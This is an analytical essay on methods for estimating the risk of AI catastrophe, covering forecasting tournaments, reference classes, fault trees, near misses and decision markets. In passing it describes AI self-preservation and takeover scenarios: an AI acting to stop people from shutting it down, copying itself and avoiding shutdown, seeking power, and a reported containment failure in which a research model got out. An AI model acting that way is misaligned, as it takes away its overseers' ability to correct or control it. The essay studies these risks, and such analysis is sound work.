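Past frequencies played little part in the arguments about AI that Hadshar collected from the teams. Those who thought the risk was low said that killing everyone would be a huge logistical problem, that an AI would gain little by hunting down people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Those who thought it was high said that an AI might use engineered pathogens, or act first to stop people from shutting it down. The teams did use historical evidence, though not records of catastrophes, to judge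 when advanced AI might arrive. Some cited the speed of recent progress, and others cited the poor record of past predictions.

Something like a base rate did appear in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's closer study of the disagreement. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for evidence that would change their minds. The median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% among the worried and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

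The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the observation that less clever species often die out when a cleverer one, such as humans, arrives. Both are generalisations from history, and each makes the conclusion of the group that uses it seem like the default. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

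The tournament itself had produced no more agreement. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the organisers say that this would be puzzling if participants were carefully updating on evidence, but less so if people look for support for what they already believe, and do so more freely when nobody can check their forecasts for decades. People with strong worries about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. This pattern fits that explanation, but it would also fit a sincere belief that the danger will come later.

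### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI had progressed much faster than most participants expected. Four of the questions were about AI systems' results on three standard tests and in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

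Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that continued the current trend. The median forecast did better than individual forecasters, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. However, predicting no change would have failed badly on AI progress, and it would be right about an unprecedented catastrophe every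 year until one happened.

The institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and how likely they thought extinction was. It had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust.

More recent scoring of forecasts confirms that most people expected AI to advance too slowly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026), superforecasters and the public forecast the previous 18 months least accurately, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Todd had also been too cautious, despite arguing in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030.

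Some of the most worried forecasters erred in the other direction. The AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI systems automating their own development during 2027. Two members of the group checked its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised that figure to about 75%.

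### Does faster progress mean a higher risk?

If people underestimated AI progress, it only partly follows that they also underestimated the danger. An estimate like Ord's multiplies the chance that very powerful AI arrives by the chance of catastrophe if it does, and faster progress is direct evidence only about its arrival. If Ord became certain that such AI would arrive this century, his 10% estimate would double to 20%. It couldn't rise further unless he also raised his estimate of the chance of catastrophe once the AI arrives.

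A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. This narrowed the gap between the groups only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of their disagreement is about what such AI would do and how people would handle it.

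The same pattern is clearer among the worried and sceptical groups of 2023. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median worried participant 88%. They differed on when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2450 among the sceptics and 2045 among the worried. They gave fairly similar chances of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried.

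Faster progress can still affect the second half of the calculation. Developers might have less time to make systems safe, and systems that arrive in the next few years could alarm forecasters more than systems that arrive in 2070. But progress can also prompt a response. Of six worried participants who lowered their estimates during the 2023 project, three cited new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

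### Choosing a reference class for AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to supply the base rates that most forecasters had done without. Freitas-Groff collected several kinds of past event that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble and worked out how often each had led to something like extinction. The resulting rates for a fifty-year period vary enormously with the kind of event.

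| Reference class | Range of estimates | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Known threats of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Incidents involving existing AI systems | 0 to 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff combines the classes in different ways and gets chances of extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

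The lowest row comes largely from asteroids, exploding stars and similar hazards, so using it as the starting point for AI applies natural-hazard odds to a danger that depends on what people build. The argument for using it is that if humans are hard to kill, they should be hard to kill by any means. But an AI with goals of its own could try again after failing, unlike an asteroid, and Freitas-Groff notes that such an AI could be much more dangerous than an accident.

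The highest row is based on what humans did to other animals, including the large mammals that vanished soon after people arrived. It puts numbers on the analogy that the worried group starts from. One problem is that humans are an extreme case, chosen because of how much damage they did, and Freitas-Groff includes adjusted figures to allow for that. The analogy also leaves out a large difference, which is that people design AI systems, test them and decide which ones to release, while mammoths had no such control over humans.

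Even within one row, the estimate depends on how the analyst counts inventions. No invention has yet caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff starts from a standard assumption under which n harmless inventions imply a risk of 0.5/(n + 1) from the next. The published figure of 6.3% corresponds to counting about seven broad categories of threatening technology, and the figure of 0.6% to counting about 81 separate inventions. Dividing the same history into more items cuts the estimated risk about tenfold.

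Critics call this method "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that it is useful to see which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. That is a fair defence of listing the classes, but it doesn't justify averaging the rows, because the average depends on weights that Freitas-Groff chose partly by intuition.

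### Why the asteroid method doesn't carry over

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no estimate of this kind should guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say a forecaster can persuade a sceptic only by arguing from past cases, from a trusted theory, or from their own good judgement. They argue that all three fail for AI.

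For asteroids, the first two work together. Scientists can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones, and they can use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, for AI, animal extinctions and industrial accidents are too different to serve as past cases, and that no theory connects the amount of computing power to the chance of losing control. Forecasters must therefore rely on judgement, and their estimates vary too widely to be much help. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of its superforecasters put it too close to zero to see on a graph.

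Breaking a judgement into steps makes it easier to inspect, but not necessarily more reliable. Hadshar quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that AI systems will seek power in seriously harmful ways by 2070. Carlsmith puts the chance at 65% that people will be able to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically, 80% that they will have strong incentives to do so, 40% that safe versions will be much harder to build, and 65% that some will then cause great harm. The product is about 14%. Raising each figure by ten percentage points would make it 25%, and lowering each by ten points would make it 6%.

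Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record, however good, can't reveal whether they exaggerate very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts, judged by the Brier score, to be 95% sure of seeing that the first is better.

That figure is much too high, because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so differences in luck hide the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. Researchers could therefore detect exaggeration of ordinary rare events, though it would take a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, that someone who is good at predicting rare events in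 general may still be bad at predicting human extinction, is harder to answer.

AI systems that make forecasts don't yet solve this problem. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, November 2026), they equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but researchers still need to learn how their skill declines on less ordinary ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules impose an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to an event that happens, so a forecaster considering a wide range of probabilities does better to report a higher figure. These are plausible reasons for bias, but they don't show how large it is. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the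 reasons for bias in the other direction because, they argue, people who want to restrict AI carry the burden of proof.

They add that anyone who does use these numbers should prefer the superforecasters' estimates to the AI experts'. The tournament's results have weakened the case for that advice, because the two groups were equally accurate overall and the superforecasters were further off on AI.

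### Deciding without a reliable number

The usual defence of these estimates is that people have to decide what to do about the risks with or without them. Someone who calls a risk negligible, or a precaution unnecessary, has made a rough estimate without writing it down. A written number is at least easier to question and to compare with a later one.

How reliable a risk estimate has to be depends on how much harm acting on it would do. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, and a safety rule would halve the chance of it. If the rule did as much harm as losing 4,000 lives, it would be worth having at any risk above 1 in 100,000. Superforecasters in the tournament put the risk of an AI catastrophe that large by 2100 at 2.13%, and AI experts put it at 12%, so either estimate would justify the rule. If the rule did as much harm as losing 20 million lives,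 the risk would have to exceed 5%, and only the AI experts' estimate would justify it.

Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics can therefore largely agree on cheap measures. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help under a range of estimates and do good on balance even if the risk is negligible. Participants in the forecasting studies also came close to agreeing. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and when asked in the tournament how to divide an extra $10,000 among different dangers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share.

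The main dispute is about restrictive measures, such as stopping AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a government which limits people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that an unexplained probability isn't one. That is a strong argument against restricting AI on the authority of a survey. But they also say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, and a reader objected that the same uncertainty applies to this claim. If nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify a restriction, nobody can estimate it well enough to say that a restriction would raise it. The reader added that good policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

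The objection is right. Putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions is a defensible political principle that determines who has to argue first, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

### Can experience settle the argument?

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay, argues that disagreements about AI risk, unlike most disagreements about probability, can't be settled by waiting for more data. Each year without a catastrophe fits a theory in which disaster is coming almost as well as a theory in which it isn't, so it hardly changes the odds between them.

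Waiting might do little to settle the disagreement between the two groups of 2023. The worried group gave an 80% chance of reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe, and the sceptics gave 99.88%, which is only 1.25 times as high. Someone who was evenly divided between the two views in 2023 would put about 56% on the sceptics' view in 2100 if no catastrophe had occurred.

The essay goes too far when it says that even a thousand safe years would not affect the disagreement. A few decades without a catastrophe would be strong evidence against a theory that gives AI a steady 10% chance of causing one each year. The argument holds for theories in which AI becomes dangerous only above some level of ability, because those theories predict safety for as long as AI stays below that level.

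Incidents ought to be more informative than quiet years, because rival theories may disagree about how often incidents will happen. But the essay warns that people can read the same incident in opposite ways. If a new model finds many unknown security flaws, one person might conclude that AI is advancing faster than attempts to control it, and another that the scare will bring in regulation before anything worse happens. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 can be read both ways, because the containment of a research model failed and the company then stopped.

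The essay's remedy is for rivals to agree in advance on a warning sign and on which way it should move their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried something similar in 2023. One of the best questions its participants found was whether an independent evaluator would report by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if an evaluator reported this, and the worried group less so if none did. But the institute expected the answer to narrow a typical gap between the two groups only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

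A count of incidents can give a base rate for incidents, but to turn it into a chance of extinction, an analyst also has to estimate how likely a small failure is to become an enormous one. Astronomers can do this because the same population of objects produces both small and large impacts, while volcanologists still argue about whether they can. Freitas-Groff tried it for AI by fitting curves to the severity of past incidents and extending them to 8 billion deaths, and described the result as a "tenuous and poor fit". Most recorded incidents involved systems that could not have killed everyone, so the curves are weak evidence about systems that could. Developers also fix the faults that incidents reveal, which changes the rate the analyst is trying to measure.

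## How can a risk that depends on choices be estimated?

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed published estimates of existential and catastrophic risk in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. They found that 45% of their sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, with no direct reference to a model or data. They also informally rated the available methods on four criteria: how well a method uses the evidence, how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply it, and how useful the results are.

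| Method | Use of evidence | Uncertainty | Ease | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from past events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| One person's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
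| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

No method does well on every criterion, and the better ones tend to be harder to apply. Each rating also covers very different hazards. For example, extrapolation gets a low mark for its use of evidence, although it works well for asteroid impacts.

Beard and colleagues generally treat an estimate as describing "business as usual", in which people keep working about as hard to reduce the risk as they did at the time of the estimate. For a risk that depends on choices, that assumption can matter more than anything else in the calculation.

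### A separate number for each choice

Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI developers race and a 40% chance that they coordinate. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if they race and 4% if they coordinate. The overall risk is then 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 4%, or 13.6%. (These numbers are invented, but Gan's race model has an even wider gap.)

Someone who sees only the 13.6% total can't tell that racing is five times as dangerous as coordinating. The total would be the same if the risk were 13.6% whatever developers did, and then there would be no safety reason to negotiate. A change in the total can also have different causes. If coordination became 80% likely, the total would fall to 7.2%, although neither racing nor coordinating would be any safer. It would also fall to 7.2% if the chance of a race stayed at 60% and better safety research cut the risk of racing to 9.3%.

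An insurer who can't influence developers needs the overall figure, but a government that could bring about coordination needs the conditional estimates of 20% and 4%, because the chance of coordination depends on its own decisions. Conditional estimates also avoid most of the problems with reflexive forecasts, as long as the forecast affects the risk only by influencing the choice.

Conditional estimates require a clear description of each choice. For instance, forecasters might disagree about whether the White House accord of September 2026 counts as coordination, since it is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Two forecasters could both estimate a 4% risk with coordination but have very different agreements in mind.

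### AI and human-caused epidemics

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then asked how the estimate would change if AI reached certain abilities, and if companies and governments adopted safeguards.

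| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protections against users who try to trick a model into breaking its rules, and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. The right comparison for the 0.4% is the 1.25%, because both assume AI has helped non-experts make influenza virus. Based on these medians, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

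The estimates can be checked against one another. The 0.3% is an average over futures in which AI passes the virology test and futures in which it doesn't. Someone who held both median views could give AI at most a 20% chance of passing in time, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Most participants did expect AI not to pass until after 2030. Medians from a group needn't fit together exactly, because different people may supply them.

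AI had in fact already passed the test, since OpenAI's o3 model matched the top virologists by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Taken literally, the experts' estimates then implied a risk of 1.5%. But Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that a different panel of 77 forecasters, surveyed by the institute some months later, again gave a median of 0.3%. The new question also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, which should have raised the estimate. The panels may have disagreed, or the test may have seemed less important once a model had passed it.

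The second survey asked forecasters to predict the results of an experiment by the nonprofit Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to AI models and the internet, 5.2% completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could be due to chance. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%, respectively. Superforecasters came closest, with 16% and 8%, while virologists expected 40% and 30%.

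Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also said that if the experiment were repeated with newer models, and a quarter of the AI group succeeded while the internet group stayed at 5%, their median estimate would be 0.7%. The 2025 result is weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable, but the conditional estimates show how much a new result should change these forecasters' estimates.

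### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards through the failures that could lead to it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to a reactor safety study that American regulators published in 1975. When several safeguards must all fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities of failure, provided the failures are independent. When any one of several failures would be enough, the analyst can add the probabilities if they are small.

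Some parts of a tree can have base rates even if the disaster itself has none. No false alarm has started a nuclear war, but there have been several serious ones. In November 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a huge Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip set off another warning. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and in January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a possible attack. Four false alarms in 81 years is about 5% a year, which is probably too low because governments may have kept others secret.

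The rest of the tree depends on judgement. Suppose that a false alarm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a nuclear launch in calm times and a 1 in 10 chance in a crisis, and that crises take up 5% of the time. If the yearly chance of a false alarm is also 5%, the yearly risk of a launch is 5% × (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.1), or about 0.03%, and crises account for 84% of it. None of the four alarms happened at a moment as dangerous as October 1962, so an analyst who judged leaders' reactions only from those four might use 1 in 1,000 throughout and get 0.005%, about a sixth of the risk.

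A tree can also help governments choose between precautions. In this tree, halving the number of false alarms would halve the risk, while halving the time spent in crises would cut it by 42%.

A Bayesian network extends a fault tree to causes that affect several events at once, as a crisis might affect both the number of alarms and how leaders react to them. Each event has a table of probabilities, with a row for every combination of its causes. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a standard network can't include feedback loops, although rivals respond to each other. Analysts can represent these responses by adding a layer for each month or year, but each layer needs more estimates.

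*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates one narrow risk, that a lone attacker or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model multiplies the number of people able to do this by the share who would try in a given year and by the chance that an attempt causes an epidemic. Righetti based the inputs on past bioterrorism, comparable events in other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with specialists.

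The estimated risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0% a year if AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only about sevenfold because most of the additional people have less training in biology and Righetti judges them less likely to try. The ranges are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI help and from 0.15% to 13% with it.

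Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a more general procedure. Analysts choose a scenario and estimate the number of attackers, how often they try, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage. They do this first for attackers who don't use AI, so they can use historical data where it exists. Experts then estimate a range for each number if attackers used an AI model with a given test score. A computer draws thousands of values from these ranges to produce a range for the total.

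Barrett and colleagues applied this to nine kinds of cyber attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Nine security experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, and the team experimented with using language models in place of experts to produce estimates on a larger scale. A human expert checked the models' answers for implausible values. Jackson and colleagues warn that this approach could be circular, because the models that supply the estimates are much like the models whose risks are being measured.

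A tree can expose a gap in an argument even without probabilities. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set out the steps from an AI failure to extinction, collapse or permanent loss of human control. They decline to give probabilities but require separate evidence for each step. For example, evidence that AI could badly disrupt society doesn't show that people would be unable to recover.

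### Near misses

Near misses can provide data when disasters are too rare to count. Beard and colleagues give an asteroid example in their discussion of the risk analyst Gordon Woo. If asteroids of a certain size have a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance that a century of records contains no impact. An analyst who looked only at impacts would then probably underestimate the risk.

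Close passes give a better estimate. A circle ten times as wide as the Earth has 100 times the area, so roughly 100 times as many asteroids should pass through it as hit the Earth, if we ignore the Earth's gravity. About 40 pass through it in a century, and dividing by 100 gives 0.4 expected impacts per century, or 0.4% a year.

This works because geometry determines what share of close passes become impacts. Nobody has an equivalent rule for what share of false alarms lead to war. In 1983 the Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false, partly because it showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to involve many more. We don't know how many other officers would have done the same, or what their superiors would have done if they hadn't.

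People also fix problems after near misses. After the 1979 alarm, the United States built a separate site for testing its warning software, which made that mistake less likely to recur. The alarm is therefore poor evidence of how likely a training tape is to cause a false alarm today, but it is still evidence that complicated warning systems can fail in ways their designers didn't expect.

The same difficulties apply to the containment failure that led to OpenAI's pause in September 2026. Incidents like this could supply a base rate for one part of a fault tree. To calculate it, analysts need to know how many models ran, for how long, and how many got out. Three failures among 100 models would be a rate of 3%, but three among 10,000 would be 0.03%. Analysts would still have to judge how much harm an escaped model might do and whether staff would stop it in time.

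Jackson and colleagues say that near misses in AI are not well documented, and that developers may publicise successes more readily than failures. A rise in reported incidents could therefore mean more failures, better monitoring or greater honesty. The count would be much more useful if every company were required to report its containment failures and the number of systems it had tested.

### Guesses in smaller pieces

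In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal says such estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them, partly because the wording of a question can easily change the answer. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median estimate was 5%. When it gave them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. These were members of the public, and experts' answers may depend less on wording, but conditional estimates also rely on people answering this sort of question.

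Splitting a problem into steps can introduce new errors. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, assuming that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Multiplying those chances gives about 2% if the stages are independent. If a single factor, such as Trump's popularity with Republican voters, had decided all six stages, his chance would have been 50%. titotal thinks treating the stages as independent was the most likely flaw in Silver's forecast.

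Jackson and colleagues say that models of AI risk usually treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. Accounting for these dependencies is laborious because modelers have to consider each pair of inputs, and five inputs form 10 pairs while ten form 45.

Estimates of how much a risk changes may be more reliable than estimates of its level. Righetti's estimates rise about sevenfold with AI help, and the median estimate from 11 reviewers rises sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.6%. The experts in the study by Williams and colleagues expected a fivefold rise if AI passed the virology test. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scenarios differ, Righetti worked on both studies, and the reviewers were responding to Righetti's report. Agreement among several models is good evidence only if they would have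 gone wrong in different ways.

Researchers can also test parts of a model. The Active Site experiment tested one part of the biological risk, and AI helped less than most forecasters had predicted. Testing a whole model is much harder. Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, but analysts can't check a model of AI catastrophe this way unless the catastrophe they are trying to prevent happens. They can vary each input to see which ones most affect the result, but that doesn't show whether the model is right.

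*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that nobody can list all the ways frontier AI might cause harm, and probabilities lose much of their meaning when the possible outcomes are unknown. This is a serious problem for any claim about total risk. A tree that omits routes to disaster generally gives too low a total, even if every number in it is correct. The problem is less serious for narrower questions, such as whether checking DNA orders would make one known kind of attack less likely.

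### The choice nobody makes

If developers coordinate, nobody will find out whether the 20% estimate for racing was right. Boeken and colleagues distinguish forecasts that are correct for the actions people might take from forecasts that are also correct for actions they certainly won't take. We can use outcomes to test only the first kind, even though the estimate for a rejected action may be the reason people rejected it.

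Designers of decision markets have tried to solve this problem. In a decision market, people bet on the result of each option, and bets on options that aren't chosen are cancelled. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the top-rated option can fail to reward honest forecasts. The standard remedy is to choose at random, giving every option some chance, and to give more weight to the results of unlikely choices. If racing had a 1% chance of being chosen, for example, its result would count 100 times as much as if it had been certain to be chosen.

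*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that this remedy sometimes requires the decision-maker to choose an option that forecasters expect to be worse. In the example of racing and coordination, a 1% chance of choosing to race would raise the risk from 4% to 4.16%. Hospitals can accept something similar when they run clinical trials, but no government should risk starting a race to score forecasters. A single result also wouldn't distinguish a 4% risk from a 20% risk very well.

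The paper's alternative is to ask for forecasts of a proxy, an observable outcome that is informative about the options but doesn't depend on which one the decision-maker chooses. The Active Site result was a rough example, since it would become known whatever governments did about safeguards. Forecasters have a reason to be honest about a proxy, but estimating the risk of catastrophe from it still requires judgement.

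### When a pause is a sign of danger

A conditional estimate can be accurate and still lead to a bad decision. Suppose a lab's private safety tests give alarming results 20% of the time. If the lab continues, the risk of catastrophe is 30% after an alarming result and 5% after a reassuring one. Pausing halves these risks, to 15% and 2.5%. The lab pauses after 80% of alarming results and 10% of reassuring ones.

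| | Lab continues | Lab pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk for an outsider who learns only what the lab did | 6.3% | 10.8% |
| Risk if someone imposes the decision whatever the tests show | 10% | 5% |

News of a pause should worry an outsider, because it suggests that the tests went badly. The conditional estimates in the first row reflect this. But a regulator deciding whether to order a pause needs the causal estimates in the second row. Using the first row for that decision would repeat the error of comparing past years with and without government action, although here the forecasters have made no mistake, because they were answering a different question.

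In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight imagines people betting on the risk of nuclear war if President Trump orders American forces to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. The odds would reflect the danger that direct combat with Russia could cause a nuclear war. But the order would also suggest that the president was in a mood to take other risks, and the odds would reflect that too. They would therefore be a poor measure of the no-fly zone's own effect on the risk of war.

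Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed using such markets to make decisions, warned in 2013 that prices could mislead if decision-makers knew things that traders didn't. In reply to Dynomight, he argued that bets and decisions should use the same kind of conditional probability, but he didn't say which kind. This doesn't solve the regulator's problem, because the lab in the example has seen tests that outside forecasters haven't.

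Publishing the test results would largely fix this problem. Forecasters could then estimate the risk separately for alarming results (30% without a pause, 15% with one) and reassuring results (5% and 2.5%). In both cases, a pause halves the estimated risk. If the results have to stay secret, forecasters can instead estimate the risk if a court ordered the pause for reasons unrelated to safety. They may find that hard to imagine, but it separates the effect of a pause from what a decision to pause would reveal about the test results.

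The biological estimates could have the same problem. Governments might require DNA companies to check their orders because of a frightening near miss, in which case the rule would be a sign of danger as well as a protection. If the experts had that in mind, their 0.4% estimate would understate how much the safeguards help. The estimate would overstate the benefit if they imagined unusually careful governments that would also take other precautions.

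### Which estimate for which decision

The methods suit different questions, and a good answer to one can be a poor answer to another.

| Question | Suitable estimate | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How much danger should someone with no influence expect? | One overall probability | A forecast of what people will choose |
| Which policy would reduce the risk more? | A causal estimate for each policy | Clearly defined policies and the same starting conditions |
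| Which safeguard needs attention first? | A fault tree or Bayesian network | The main routes to disaster and the causes they share |
| How often does a particular safeguard fail? | A base rate from incidents and near misses | Full reporting and a count of opportunities |
| Is the risk below an agreed limit? | The upper end of a range, preferably from several models | Some allowance for routes that nobody has listed |

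Jackson and colleagues say that an estimate that is probably too low can still help people choose between precautions, but that setting or enforcing a limit may require a cautious upper figure. If the limit were 2% a year, the risk would be within it according to Righetti's central estimate of 1.0%, but well above it at the upper end of the range, 13%. A regulator would have to say in advance which figure counts, because otherwise a company could choose the one that lets it release its system.
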